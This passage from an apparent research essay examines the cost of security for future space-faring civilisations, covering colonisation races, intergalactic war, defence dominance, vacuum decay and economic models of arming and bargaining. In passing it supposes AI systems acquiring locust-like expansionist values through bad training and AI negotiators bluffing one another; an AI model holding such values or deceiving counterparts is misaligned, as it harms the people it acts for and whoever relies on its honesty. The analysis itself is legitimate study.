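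Over a trillion trillion light years, even that handicap would let the Locusts surround the Eudaimonians and take nearly everything. But the expansion of the universe is carrying distant galaxies out of reach, so the race must end after some billions of light years. Hanson's selection for speed also depends on colonists' aims varying from one generation to the next. Shulman noted that probes could compare redundant copies of their instructions and correct errors, which would make mutations far rarer than in living things.

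Copying the Locusts protects the Eudaimonians' share of the universe, but it doesn't reduce the resources the race consumes. Shulman accepted that the Eudaimonians would also burn resources for speed, at least at first. He expected them to stop because a faster probe is worth less when few empty galaxies remain, and burning the last ones would gain them nothing. They could cut back well before then. This might save a large share of the resources, because about half the volume of a sphere lies in the outermost fifth of its radius, so settlers would claim much of their territory late in the race.

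Hanson replied in the comments that the plan could work for a civilisation that controlled a large part of the frontier at the start, but that it would take "a lot of foresight and self-control". Shulman answered that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a human with that much patience. He seems right, because the colonists in Hanson's model become impatient through many generations of selection, and designers who can fix a probe's aims at launch can prevent that.

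Another commenter doubted that settlers could defend what they had won. If they had to keep putting everything into weapons to survive, they would never begin to spend on welfare. Shulman thought that the distances between stars would help them, and that settlers who feared an attack could at least use their resources quickly on things they valued. But a colder universe would allow far more computation for the same energy, so settlers may want to wait a very long time before using most of what they have. Sandberg warns that using resources too early could reduce their value by a factor of 10³⁰. If that is even roughly right, fear of losing territory could lead settlers to waste much more than the fuel they burned to claim it.

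### Rivals who want the burning itself

Shulman's reply works if burning extra resources gives the Locusts little advantage. Carlsmith considers the case where it gives them a large one. A locust-like colonist that reaches a new galaxy might burn all of it to travel to the next one 1% faster. An owner who wanted people to live in the galaxy, or an AI that wanted to turn it into paperclips, would defeat its own purpose by doing the same. Those two could agree not to burn galaxies, but the locust-like colonist has no reason to join them because it wants to burn galaxies.

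The speed of light limits how much speed a colonist can gain by burning more resources. A probe already moving at 0.99c can become at most about 1% faster, which would save at most about 20,000 years over a gap of two million light years. That lead would still win the next galaxy if nobody else could match it. But if dust or radiation holds every probe to the same top speed, and other colonists can reach that speed using few resources, the locust-like colonist gains nothing by burning a whole galaxy.

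Locust-like values also make security costs harder to measure. When a human-run civilisation burns a star to keep up with a rival, that is a security cost, but any star a locust-like rival burns is part of that rival's share. Even if the Locusts and Eudaimonians divided space evenly and burned nothing on the way, the Eudaimonians would have only half.

It is hard to judge whether such rivals will exist. The main reason to expect them is selection. An owner that at first wants power as a means to something else might gain an edge by coming to want it for its own sake. Carlsmith sees this as a constant pressure in any competitive world. A long race among colonies that could change their aims might produce locust-like values even if nobody had designed them.

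But that argument requires aims to change over many generations, and Shulman's point about error correction applies here too. Someone could build a locust-like AI deliberately, though few people seem likely to pay for a huge expansion that promised them nothing in return. A badly trained AI might also end up with such values by accident. Carlsmith concedes that it is a little like cheating to pick, from all possible values, the ones hardest for good values to compete with. Pure locusts seem unlikely to control much of the universe at the start. The initial owners seem much more likely to care partly about expansion and partly about other things, which would give them some reason to make a deal.

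Even a small number of pure locusts could matter if they outran everyone else. Carlsmith therefore takes seriously the option of preventing them, despite the control this would require. He also warns against assuming that a universe of locusts would be worthless. They would need advanced intelligence to build spaceships and compete with one another, and some might be conscious. He leaves open how much else that people value would survive.

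### More probes instead of faster ones

In 2026 Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI and philosophy, cited Hanson's race as a reason to doubt that competition only divides up a fixed total. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, disagreed. He thought a very small fraction of an owner's resources could send a huge number of probes at close to the maximum speed, so burning more resources would not win more territory. He also thought the owners in such a race were unlikely to have strongly locust-like values, which would make a deal easier to reach. But he called his view of the physics a current best guess and said he had not looked into it seriously.

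Dai granted that extra speed eventually stops being worth the resources it takes, but replied that racers could send more ships. In his simple model, two players each own half of one galaxy and compete for a second. Each player's share of the second galaxy equals its share of the total effort, and that effort uses up resources it already owns. Each does best by using a quarter of a galaxy, so they divide the second galaxy equally and use up half a galaxy in total. This is Tullock's contest with a decisiveness of 1, and the lottery tickets in Sandberg's exception work in the same way. If ten players each own a tenth of the first galaxy, under the same formula they use up 90% of it, or 45% of the two galaxies together.

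The model doesn't determine what share of the universe the players would lose, because that depends on how many separate contests they fight. Suppose the two players could launch directly at a hundred galaxies instead of one. Each would like to spend 25 galaxies' worth of effort but has only half a galaxy to spend. Even if they both spent it all, they would lose one galaxy out of 101. If they instead had to take the hundred galaxies one at a time, with a new contest for each, they would together spend half a galaxy on every step and nearly half of the total by the end. The players would therefore waste a small fraction of what they won if they expanded in a few long jumps, but could waste a large fraction if they needed many short ones.

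Another participant in the exchange, who had spent some time on the question the previous year, had come to doubt Hanson's conclusion. He put the chance that uncoordinated settlement would squander most of the galaxy's resources at around 30%. One of his reasons was that settlers could probably reach every star in the galaxy in one or two jumps, which leaves little room for selection. He thought travel between galaxies was more of a problem, and Sandberg's calculations support this. The expansion of the universe gradually slows a coasting probe relative to the galaxies around it, so one launched at half the speed of light can reach 86% farther if it speeds up again every billion years. Slow racers would therefore want to stop along the way, and each stop is a chance for another contest. Probes travelling close to the speed of light gain much less from stopping.

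Racers may also be unable to use a star's energy quickly enough for it to matter. A star like the Sun shines for about ten billion years. Our galaxy is roughly 100,000 light years across, so racers who captured all of a star's light while probes crossed the galaxy would use about one part in 100,000 of its lifetime output. Dai suggested that they might convert matter to energy much faster by feeding it to small black holes, which should give off radiation as they shrink. If that worked, racers could consume whole stars in time to affect the next contest.

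Nobody in the exchange claimed to have settled the matter, and the participant who gave the 30% estimate thought there were no strong arguments either way. A race for speed alone would probably not consume most of the universe, because one solar system could supply the fuel to reach all of it. A race to send the most probes could still be very wasteful, particularly between galaxies, if racers had to win their territory in many stages and could turn stars into fuel faster than their rivals could arrive.

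## The view that defence is cheap

Races for territory end once every star has an owner. After that, the cost of security depends on how hard it is to take a star from an owner who has had time to prepare. If attackers had to spend a thousand times as much as defenders, few would attack, and owners might keep nearly all their wealth for other things.

### When nobody attacks

In the basic model of conflict, a side's arms are equally good for taking goods and for protecting them. Grossman and Kim (1995), in *Swords or Plowshares*, modelled attack and defence as separate purchases, with offensive weapons for seizing other people's property and fortifications that can only protect one's own. They asked whether rivals could settle into a "nonaggressive equilibrium", in which nobody buys offensive weapons and everyone's property is fully secure.

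A simple version with one owner and one potential raider shows when this can happen. The owner has 100 units of resources, spends H on fortifications and turns the rest into 100 − H units of goods. The raider sees the fortifications and then decides how much, G, to spend on weapons. Grossman and Kim used a contest formula that can favour one side, as Garfinkel and Skaperdas explain. Let d be the number of units a raider must spend to match one unit of fortification. The raider then seizes this fraction of the goods:

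G / (dH + G)

Raiding pays if the first unit of weapons brings in more than one unit of goods. That first unit seizes about 1/(dH) of the goods, so it brings in (100 − H)/(dH). The owner can bring this down to 1, and so keep the raider at home, by spending

H = 100 / (1 + d)

If a raider must spend 9 units to match one unit of fortification (d = 9), full deterrence takes 10% of the owner's resources. If the raider must spend 99, it takes 1%. Full deterrence is the owner's best choice when d is at least 1. At d = 1, it takes half of the owner's resources. When d is below 1, the owner does better to tolerate some raiding. At d = 0.25, for example, the owner spends 50 on fortifications, produces 50 and loses 25 to a raider who has spent 12.5 on weapons. Together they have 37.5 left of the original 100.

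The share doesn't depend on wealth here either. At d = 99, an owner with 10,000 units has to spend 100, which is still 1%, because a richer estate is a more tempting target. An advantage for defence can make the share small, but the share falls as wealth grows only if growth also raises d.

Extra rivals matter much less than in the basic model, where ten equal sides spend 90% of their resources on arms. Each raider considers only whether its first weapon would bring in more resources than it uses, so fortifications that deter one raider will also deter a hundred. This result depends on the formula's decisiveness being 1. If decisiveness were lower, the first few weapons would achieve so much that some raiding would always be worthwhile, however strong the fortifications.

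Peace of this kind still costs something. Chowdhury (2025), in *The attack-and-defense conflict with the gun-and-butter dilemma*, notes that even people who don't want other people's property have to pay to defend their own. Grossman (2004), in *Peace and War in Territorial Disputes*, considers why borders are usually fortified even under a peaceful settlement. Fortifications decay, so their owner has to keep paying for them. The stock of arms may at least stop growing. In Fearon's *Arming and Arms Races* (2011), two equal states can build up their arms until neither would gain enough from suddenly arming further to make an attack worthwhile.

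Full security can also slow growth. Grossman and Kim's *Predation and Accumulation* (1995) models two dynasties, one of which may prey on the other. While the predators are relatively poor, their victims prefer to tolerate some theft. Over the generations the predators catch up and property becomes less secure, until the victims choose full deterrence. The generations that do so build up productive capital more slowly than those just before them, who tolerated theft.

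A modest advantage for defence might not help. In *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, Trager (2024) models two states that choose how much to arm and whether to attack. They do best when defence has a large advantage, because deterrence is then cheap, and worse when attack has a large advantage, because war is then likely. They do worst somewhere in between. People who expect security to be cheap therefore need a reason to think that defence will have a large advantage, and the distances between galaxies may be one.

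### War between two galaxies

In November 2025 the AI researcher Beren Millidge tried to work out how a war between the Milky Way and the Andromeda galaxy, 2.5 million light years away, would go. He assumed that each galaxy has a single owner who can use the energy of all its stars, that the owners are about equally strong, that both have reached the limits of technology, and that nothing travels faster than light. He considered three kinds of weapon.

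The fastest weapon is a laser. Each owner could surround its stars with energy collectors, known as Dyson spheres, and use them to fire synchronised beams at a spot a few hundred kilometres wide. At the 10³⁵ watts Millidge assumes, the beams would deliver enough energy in a few milliseconds to blow the Earth apart. Nobody would see the attack coming, because no warning could travel faster than the beams.

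But the attacker has to aim using light that left the target 2.5 million years ago, and the beam takes another 2.5 million years to arrive. The attacker can still hit stars and planets, because they move predictably enough, but a habitat can escape by changing course at random. If it alters its speed by one metre per second, after five million years it will be about 160 billion kilometres from where the attacker expected. An attacker who could hit a thousand spots every second would need more than 30 million years to cover the area where that habitat might be.

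Projectiles can find moving targets because they carry sensors and engines. One that hits a habitat at 90% of the speed of light needs no explosives. But it travels more slowly than the light from its launch, so a defender who spots the launch has more than 250,000 years to prepare. The defender can use a laser to blind the projectile's sensors, burn material off its surface and push it slightly off course. The projectile will then almost certainly fly through the galaxy without hitting anything, so the defender doesn't have to destroy it.

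An invasion fleet takes a lot of resources to launch because it must carry fuel for braking, and its exhaust points towards the defender for thousands of years as it slows. Any ships that survive face an enemy with a whole galaxy's industry nearby, while their own supplies are millions of light years away. Millidge thinks invaders would have a chance only after a long bombardment. Even then, they would probably start with small self-replicating probes that hid in damaged regions and slowly built weapons. The defender would need patrols throughout the galaxy to find them.

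An anonymous critic, in *Is space warfare really defense-dominant*, raises nine objections to this analysis and calls three of them major, but accepts that its conclusion is probably right. One of the major objections is that laser beams spread out as they travel, so the mirrors that focus them would have to be far larger than the thousands of kilometres across that Millidge suggests. The critic thinks they would have to be at least 10¹⁴ metres across, but the critic's own formula gives about 10¹¹ metres for near-infrared light and a spot 300 kilometres in radius. That is two thirds of the distance from the Earth to the Sun, which may be feasible for a civilisation that can build Dyson spheres.

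The critic also argues that lasers all over a galaxy could not coordinate during a battle, because signals between them would take thousands of years. But their operators could set targets and firing times long beforehand, as Millidge proposes, because the targets would move predictably. The critic's third objection is that black holes, which Millidge suggests as emergency shields, would focus light instead of blocking it. This seems right, but Millidge's argument doesn't depend on those shields.

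The critic also estimates that pushing a million-tonne projectile off course would take about 10²⁰ joules. That is a lot, but launching the projectile at 90% of the speed of light takes more than 10²⁶ joules, so the defender would use about a millionth as much energy as the attacker.

That estimate gives the defender over an hour to push the projectile. But a defender who first sees it one light hour away has less than seven minutes, because the projectile follows so closely behind its own light. A later push has to be stronger, but even if it took a hundred times as much energy, the defender would use only about a ten-thousandth of what the attacker used. Finding and tracking projectiles may take more resources than pushing them, particularly if an attacker sends swarms of small ones mixed with decoys.

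### Costs outside the defence budget

Millidge concludes that a prepared owner could survive such a war by diverting "a relatively small fraction" of its resources, though he gives no figure. An attacker would probably use more resources than it could hope to win, so even an AI that wanted only paperclips would make more of them by not attacking.

Rob Wiblin of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, who presented the analysis in a 2026 video, concluded that probably not much of the universe's resources would go to waste in the long run. He expects each galaxy to remain with whoever settles it first, so the division of resources would depend almost entirely on a settlement phase lasting a few million years. His conclusion leaves out the resources that settlers use up in racing one another. It is also mainly about war, and owners who never fight can still use a lot of resources to make themselves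 hard to attack.

Much of what the defender gives up in Millidge's scenario would not appear in a defence budget. A civilisation would find it most convenient to live around stars, where energy is plentiful, but anything that orbits a star is an easy target for lasers. Millidge therefore recommends extracting the hydrogen from stars and distributing it among billions of habitats that change course at random and generate power by fusion. Moving them takes energy, and he accepts that this arrangement would be less efficient than Dyson spheres. The defender would also need spare factories and sensors, hidden on obscure orbits and perhaps idle for millions of years.

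An owner who gave up black holes for scattered fusion reactors could lose more than 98% of the energy available from the same hydrogen. Fusing hydrogen into helium turns about 0.7% of its mass into energy, while matter spiralling into a fast-spinning black hole can release around 40%. The loss would be a security cost even if the owner had hardly any weapons. Millidge's defender could avoid much of it by keeping a power station at the black hole, beaming its energy to the habitats and accepting that an enemy might destroy the station. Smaller black holes might also be movable.

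Scattering slows communication too. A signal at the speed of light would cross a computer as wide as the Earth in about 0.04 seconds. If its parts were as far apart as the Earth and the Sun, the signal would take more than eight minutes, about 12,000 times as long. Millidge expects dense centres of computation to support faster and more powerful minds, but an owner who fears bombardment can't rely on them. How much this matters depends on what the owner ultimately wants. The delays might hardly affect a civilisation of many separate communities, but one that wanted a single enormous mind would lose much of what it cared about.

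The owner can't wait for a threat before scattering, because a laser attack comes without warning. It also can't tell from a rival's equipment whether an attack is likely, since the same lasers could be carrying power around the rival's galaxy. It therefore has to stay scattered however long peace lasts. Suppose it spends 1 unit out of 100 on lasers and sensors, and scattering cuts what it gets from the other 99 by a fifth. The defence budget is 1%, but security reduces what the owner can enjoy by about 21%, from 100 units to about 79.

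### Closer and less equal rivals

Defenders lose much of their advantage at shorter distances, though Millidge thinks they would still be slightly ahead in a war between neighbouring star systems. If the enemy is five light years away, its information about a habitat's position is only ten years old when its beam arrives. By then, a habitat that had changed its speed by one metre per second would be about 316,000 kilometres from its expected position. The attacker who needed more than 30 million years to search for a habitat in another galaxy would need little over an hour to search the area where this one could be. To be equally hard to find, this habitat would have to change its speed by about 500 kilometres per second.

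So the argument from distance is strongest for owners who each hold a whole galaxy. Rivals that share a galaxy might have to spend far more on security. Millidge expects short wars early on in galaxies that several groups of settlers reach at about the same time. His analysis is even less reassuring about AI systems on Earth, where a missile can reach any data centre within about half an hour. Wiblin stresses that humans are extremely vulnerable while they all live on one planet, though he thinks they could almost certainly have backups on random orbits around the solar system within a thousand years.

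The anonymous critic also objects to the assumption that the two sides are equally strong. One civilisation might be millions of years ahead of another, and Millidge grants that an unprepared young civilisation could lose everything to a surprise attack. A prepared owner has less to fear, at least from an enemy who wants a profit. In the simple version of Grossman and Kim's model, a raider's wealth doesn't affect its decision to attack, because a war that costs more than it brings in is a bad investment however rich the raider is.

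A small defence budget may not stop an enemy who simply wants to do harm. Suppose an owner with 100 units has spent 1 on fortifications, and an attacker must spend 99 to match that. A rival with 10,000 units could overcome half of the owner's defences for about 1% of its wealth, and would consider that worthwhile if it hated the owner enough. To stop such a rival, the owner would have to spend in proportion to the rival's wealth instead of its own. Wiblin replies that the attack would be visible across the universe and might bring in other civilisations on the owner's side. He also thinks an attacker who wanted the owner to stop doing something could probably achieve that more cheaply through negotiation or trade.

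Millidge assumes that the scattered parts of each civilisation remain loyal to it and expects cryptography to protect them from cyberattack. He also leaves out weapons nobody has thought of yet. These could favour defence as easily as attack, but because they might exist, we shouldn't be too confident in calculations about wars millions of years from now.

### Soft targets and vacuum decay

Greenblatt, commenting on Carlsmith's talk, estimated a probability of about 80% that space is defence-dominant, meaning that whoever reaches resources first can defend them cheaply. He therefore thought that leaving locust-like rivals unchecked would lose about 20% of the future's value on average. He seems to have reached that figure by assuming that these rivals would take almost nothing if space is defence-dominant and almost everything if it is not.

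Greenblatt's reason for the 80% was much the same as Millidge's, that attackers have to cross great distances and defenders don't. He presented the number as a judgement and did not calculate it.

He also gave what he considered a major counterargument, that the most efficient structures in space may be soft targets because they are too large to change course quickly enough to dodge. Their owners could protect themselves by building less efficient structures, but the lost efficiency would make defence very expensive in practice. By Greenblatt's definition, a world where owners keep their territory by giving up the best ways to use it may not be defence-dominant. We therefore can't work out how much security would cost just from an estimate of how often attackers would win.

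*Vacuum decay* would be a more extreme danger. Physicists don't know whether empty space is in its lowest possible energy state. If it isn't, some event might create a bubble of lower-energy space that would expand at nearly the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. Greenblatt put the chance that someone in our universe could trigger this at around 40%, based on reports from the best-informed people he had heard from. He did not count it against defence dominance, because destroying a galaxy this way doesn't give the attacker any resources.

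Vacuum decay could still make security much more expensive. Greenblatt warned that an agent with few resources might be able to destroy everything unless someone policed the technology everywhere. No wall or laser would stop a bubble once it had started, so the only defence would be to keep anyone from starting one. An owner would have to watch its own territory for attempts and somehow make sure that every other owner did the same.

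Few owners would want to destroy the universe they lived in, but someone might threaten to do it to extort resources, and a locust-like agent might value the destruction for its own sake. Greenblatt also accepted that an agent who wanted to use its resources quickly might have some reason to start a bubble, since rivals with slower plans would then have less reason to fight over what remained. The resources needed to prevent all this depend on how hard vacuum decay is to trigger. Owners would have only a few large projects to watch if it took the energy of a whole galaxy, but they might need to monitor almost everything if a small laboratory could do it.

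### Guarding a border or guarding everything

Whether security takes a smaller share of larger holdings depends partly on geometry. Suppose an owner's territory fills a sphere and only its surface needs guards. If the radius grows tenfold, the territory grows a thousandfold but its surface grows only a hundredfold, so the security share falls to a tenth of what it was. The elasticity of security cost with respect to the size of the holdings is then two thirds. But if enemies can hit any point from far away, every habitat needs its own protection, so the cost grows in proportion to the territory and the share stays the same.

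The table compares three owners who each start with wealth of 100 and spend 10 of it on security. Wealth grows in proportion to territory.

| What needs guarding | Security share at wealth 100 | At wealth 100,000 | At wealth 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the border | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Every point | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Both, at equal cost to begin with | 10% | 5.5% | 5.05% |

An owner who has to guard both its border and every point inside it spends a smaller share on the border as it grows, but its total security share never falls below the 5% it spends on protecting every point.

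The figures for a border are based on the assumption that each stretch needs the same defences however much wealth lies behind it. But a breach in a city wall can let looters into the whole city, so a richer city may need a stronger wall at every point. Its security costs could then rise as fast as its wealth, or faster. A galaxy's owner has an advantage over a city's because intruders who break in at one edge still have up to 100,000 light years to cross. The owner can fight them along the way and lose only part of its territory.

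Millidge's defender has to protect both its border and its interior. Dust clouds and sensor posts around the galaxy protect the border, and their cost would be a smaller share of a larger territory's wealth. Interior costs would grow roughly in proportion to the territory, because habitats everywhere have to stay scattered and moving to protect them from lasers, and patrols against self-replicating probes have to cover the whole interior. As an owner's holdings expanded, the share of wealth spent on security would therefore fall for a while and then level off at the share needed for these interior defences.

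## The view that bargaining will cut the cost

Owners need defences only because a rival might attack. If the owners of two galaxies trusted each other, they could do without scattered habitats and idle lasers, and both would be richer. Some people therefore hope that capable agents will see how much a contest would waste and make a deal before it starts.

The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that people can bargain their way to an efficient outcome if it is clear who owns what and bargaining costs nothing. Suppose smoke from a factory does 100 of damage to a laundry, and a filter costs 30. The factory will end up with a filter whichever side the law favours, because the laundry would pay for one if it had to. Christiano similarly expects rival groups to approach efficient outcomes in the long run, though he notes that bargaining can fail. Carlsmith considers agents who foresee a wasteful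 race and avoid it through "suitably credible and stable commitments". He mentions a common hope that better technology will make this much easier, but he thinks there is room for doubt.

Coase's conditions rarely hold between armed rivals. They often disagree about who owns what, and neither can take the other to court for breaking a promise. They may still avoid war, since an attack is hard to miss and leaves both sides worse off, but agreeing not to arm is much harder.

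### Why a settlement still takes arms

Armed rivals have good reasons to settle. Skaperdas (2006), in *Bargaining versus Fighting*, points out that war destroys things and that most people dislike large gambles. War can also leave the winner with more land than its people can farm and the loser with farmers who have no land. He thinks these reasons should make fighting rare in rich modern economies, but notes that rich countries fought terrible wars in the first half of the twentieth century.

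In his account, the two sides arm before they bargain. Each side's arsenal determines what it could expect to get if it left the talks, and therefore how much it can demand.

Garfinkel and Skaperdas use the basic model from earlier to work out how much rivals who settle would spend on arms. Two equal sides each have resources R, put F into arms and turn the rest into goods. Decisiveness is m. Suppose a war would leave the winner a fraction φ of the goods. Neither side will accept less than it could expect from fighting, which is its chance of winning times φ times the pool of goods. Settling saves the remaining 1 − φ of the pool, which they split equally.

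Extra arms improve a side's position only in the part that depends on the odds of war. One more unit still raises those odds by m/4F, but the gain is now multiplied by φ. Arming stops when

φ × (m / 4F) × 2(R − F) = 1/2

which gives

F / R = φm / (1 + φm)

At m = 1, the two sides spend 50% of their resources on arms if war would destroy nothing, 9% if it would destroy 90% of the goods and 2% if it would destroy 98%. The same reasoning works for N equal sides that all bargain together, with m(N − 1) in place of m.

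| Goods left after a war (φ) | Two sides, m = 1 | Two sides, m = 2 | Ten sides, m = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% | 67% | 90% |
| 50% | 33% | 50% | 82% |
| 10% | 9% | 17% | 47% |
| 2% | 2% | 4% | 15% |

These savings depend on how the sides divide the goods. If they divide them according to each side's odds of winning, each spends a share m/(1 + m) of its resources on arms, the same as if they were going to fight. Suppose each side has 100 units, m is 1 and war would destroy nine tenths of the goods. Rivals who fight can expect 5 units each, while rivals who settle according to the odds get 50 each. If they instead split equally the goods that war would have destroyed, each gets about 91, and this further gain is almost as large as the gain from avoiding war.

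R drops out of the formula again, so bargaining lowers the security share but doesn't make it fall as wealth grows. The share would fall if war became more destructive as the rivals got richer, which could happen if a complex economy is easier to wreck than a simple one. In *Economic Origins of War and Peace*, Coe (2012) makes the related argument that modern states have little to gain by taking wealth from one another if they have representative governments and sensitive, closely integrated economies of similar size.

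AI could also make war less destructive, which would save lives in a war but raise spending on arms in peacetime. Suppose an attacker could take over a rival's data centres and factories by hacking them, and lose only a tenth of their value. Then φ would be 0.9, and two equal sides would spend 47% of their resources on arms even if they never fought.

### Rules that ignore arms

Rivals might avoid the expense by dividing the prize under a rule that gives less weight to arms. Skaperdas models two equal rivals who divide part of a fixed prize according to their odds of winning and the rest equally. With a prize of 200 and m at 1, each side spends 50 on arms if the whole prize is divided by the odds, 25 if half is, and nothing if none is. Skaperdas concludes that norms can greatly reduce arms spending without changing the balance of power, even where nobody enforces them.

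Self-interest could sustain a norm of equal shares if war were destructive enough. Two unarmed rivals might be dividing a prize of 200 when one secretly builds a few weapons. If war would destroy 60% of the prize, the armed side could seize only 80, so it does better to take its equal share of 100. But invading an unarmed neighbour would probably do much less damage than a war between two armed states. If it destroyed only a tenth of the prize, the armed side could seize 180. Each side may therefore need enough weapons to make conquering it so destructive that its rival would prefer an equal share, even if neither uses them in bargaining.

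The damage in a war may also depend on how many weapons both sides have. Chang and Luo (2017) model this case in *Endogenous Destruction in Conflict*. Because each extra weapon destroys more of what the rivals hope to win, they have a reason to limit their arms if they expect to fight, but not if they expect to settle. Chang and Luo find that two equal sides put more into arms to protect a settlement than they would to fight a war, and that both sometimes do better by fighting. Garfinkel and Skaperdas reach the opposite result because they assume that war destroys a fixed fraction of the goods.

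Chang and Luo describe an experiment by Smith and colleagues (2014) in which players could buy weapons and choose whether to fight. They fought least often when weapons were cheap and damage rose with the number of weapons, and most often when weapons were cheap and damage was fixed. This suggests that large arsenals can prevent war by making it more destructive, but the players still had to buy the weapons.

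### Why bargains fail

So far the two sides have always reached a settlement. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asks why rational leaders sometimes don't, when agreeing in advance on the likely result of a war would save both sides its cost. If war would reduce a prize worth 200 to 160, two equal rivals can each expect 80 from fighting, so both would prefer any peaceful split of the 200 that gives each more than 80.

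The two sides may disagree about who would win. Suppose one thinks it has a 70% chance and the other thinks it has a 60% chance. They expect 112 and 96 from fighting, a total of 208, so no split of the 200 can satisfy both. They could correct the mistake by comparing evidence, but each has an incentive to exaggerate its strength to get a better deal. A side that reveals a secret weapon to prove its strength also helps its rival prepare for it.

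More capable agents would probably make fewer honest mistakes of this kind. Skaperdas notes that people who could exchange their views freely should come to agree on the odds, and AI systems could share evidence much faster than diplomats can. But they would still have reasons to bluff, and they might be better at it.

Some prizes are also hard to divide. Fearon thinks this is rarely enough to explain a war, because one side can usually compensate the other. He notes that princes used to buy and sell territory, and that the United States bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia. Rivals can also draw lots. Christiano suggests that humans with different aims could use lotteries to concentrate their influence, collecting resources now and holding the draw later, once they had become wiser. A lottery with the same odds as a war would give each side the same chance of the prize without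 destroying any of it, if the loser could be relied on to accept the result.

A harder problem is that one side may be unable to rely on the other to keep a deal, and intelligence alone doesn't solve it. Suppose a prize yields 100 this year and 100 next year. Side A has a 75% chance of winning a war this year, but side B is growing quickly and would have the same advantage next year. War at any time would destroy a tenth of the remaining yield, and a war this year would settle who gets both years' income. A can expect 135 from attacking now. If it keeps the peace, it can get at most 100 this year and, because it will be weaker, only about 27.5 next year. A therefore attacks, although both sides would prefer a deal that gave A 140 and B 60. B would willingly promise A that much, but next year it would have no reason to keep the promise.

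Neither side in this example is mistaken about anything. Powell (2004), in *The Inefficient Use of Power*, argues that such *commitment problems*, in which the sides cannot bind themselves to keep an agreement, can cause wasteful conflict even when everyone has complete information. Rapid progress in AI could make these problems worse if it led to larger and faster changes in relative power. A large advantage in striking first can also prevent a deal, because each side fears that the other will break it with a surprise attack.

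Bargains can also fail because several good deals are available and each side holds out for the one it prefers. In the game of Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. If neither does, they crash. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) treats this as a serious risk for AI systems that negotiate on people's behalf. For example, two systems might each insist on 60% of a prize because each adopted a strategy that would work well against a more accommodating opponent.

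A *safe Pareto improvement* is a change in how agents handle such clashes that leaves none of them worse off. For example, two AI systems might commit in advance to settle incompatible demands by some means less harmful than war. *Safe Pareto Improvements* describes strategies that limit how much the agents can lose and that, under certain conditions, each agent has its own reason to adopt. In *Taboo "equilibrium"*, DiGiovanni considers these improvements among the most promising ways to reduce the harm from conflict between AI systems.

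Such an arrangement might make war less harmful but armed peace more expensive. Suppose two rivals agree to simulate any war between them and divide the goods according to the result. Nothing is destroyed, so φ is 1, and by Garfinkel and Skaperdas's formula each rival spends half its resources on arms. Each would spend only 9% if it faced a real war that would destroy nine tenths of the goods. To avoid this increase, the agreement would have to prevent arms from counting for more in bargaining when conflict becomes less destructive.

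### The price of deterrence

Rivals who have nothing left to bargain over may still need arms to deter each other. *Guns, Butter, and Anarchy* (Powell 1993) models two states that repeatedly decide how to divide their resources between arms and other things, and whether to attack. Under some conditions neither ever attacks, but even in the peaceful outcome that is best for both, each keeps spending on arms because it would become a tempting target if it stopped. Powell doubts that this problem is unique to international politics, so it could also arise between other agents who cannot rely on an authority to protect them.

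This expense can weaken the peace it is meant to protect. In Fearon's 2018 model of the costs of anarchy, states use arms both to deter attack and to gain influence over other disputes. A state that keeps 90 of its 100 units for its own purposes has more to lose from war than one that keeps 60. When a state arms to deter its rival, peace becomes worth less to it, so it becomes more willing to attack. The rival then needs more arms to deter it, which makes peace less attractive to the rival too. This can happen even if neither state is mistaken about the other's intentions.

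If peace becomes expensive enough, both sides may prefer war. Peace may require them to pay for arms indefinitely, while a war can end the need for them. Coe argues that scholars have neglected this explanation for war. He attributes the Iraq War to the cost of arming, and other conflicts to other costs of peace. He explains the conflicts within Iraq after the Gulf War of 1991 by the cost of measures such as sanctions, and the American War of Independence by the cost of what he calls predation, in which one side extracts wealth from the other.

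Coe's comparison depends on what the two sides expect before a war begins, and they may badly underestimate its cost. It also depends on whether war would end the rivalry. A victory that leads to decades of occupation or brings in new enemies saves much less on arms than one that settles the dispute for good.

Patience can make this problem worse. In the two-period model by Garfinkel and Skaperdas, a war in the first period eliminates the loser, so the winner needs no arms in the second. If both periods count equally and m is 1, both sides prefer war whenever it would destroy less than 20% of the goods.

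The threshold rises steeply in Skaperdas's version with no final period. Suppose a prize yields 200 a year and both sides value each year's income at 90% of the previous year's. A war would decide who owns the prize for ever but would permanently cut its yield by 80%, to 40 a year. Skaperdas's formulas imply that in peace each side would receive 100 a year and spend all of it on arms, because even a small military advantage is worth so much in the yearly negotiations. If they went to war instead, each would spend 100 on arms once and have an even chance of winning 40 a year for ever. That chance is worth 200 today, so each side would be 100 better off than in peace.

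The result is extreme because the two sides in this model bargain anew each year and don't punish each other for building up arms. Garfinkel and Skaperdas also describe research, going back to Robert Axelrod's work in the 1980s, in which patience helps rivals cooperate. If each side keeps its arsenal small as long as the other does, and both rearm when one cheats, patient rivals have more to lose by cheating. Patience probably helps when cheating gives only a temporary advantage and hurts when it could lead to a permanent victory. Owners who expected to live for billions of years would have much to gain from a stable agreement, but also from eliminating a rival early.

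### Inspection and its dangers

To save the cost of deterrence, rivals would have to agree to limit their arms, and each would want to check that the other was complying. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that inspection is the main obstacle to such agreements. Inspectors have to see enough to detect cheating, but what they see may also help their own side attack.

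Suppose two countries each have 100 missiles hidden at scattered sites. In a surprise attack, either could find and destroy about 20 of the other's, leaving 80. They then agree to cut their arsenals to 50 each, and inspectors visit every site to count the missiles. A country that learned all the sites this way might destroy 45 of the other's missiles, leaving 5. The agreement would save both countries money, but it would also make each much easier to disarm by force.

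An arms control agreement is possible only if some level of inspection would catch cheating without making an attack attractive. Coe and Vaynman argue that arms control failed because no such level existed in Iraq after the Gulf War, among the great powers between the world wars, or between the superpowers during the Cold War. They calculate that these rivalries account for almost 40% of the world's arming over the past two centuries. If they are right, much of the waste came from a lack of safe ways to check an agreement, and better inspection methods could save a great deal.

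A country can sometimes reveal how many weapons it has without revealing where they are. For example, satellites can count missile submarines under construction or in port, but this doesn't show where the submarines will be at sea. A country can therefore prove that it has no more than an agreed number while keeping most of them safe from attack, which makes arms control easier for submarines than for weapons that are hard to count or easy to hit.

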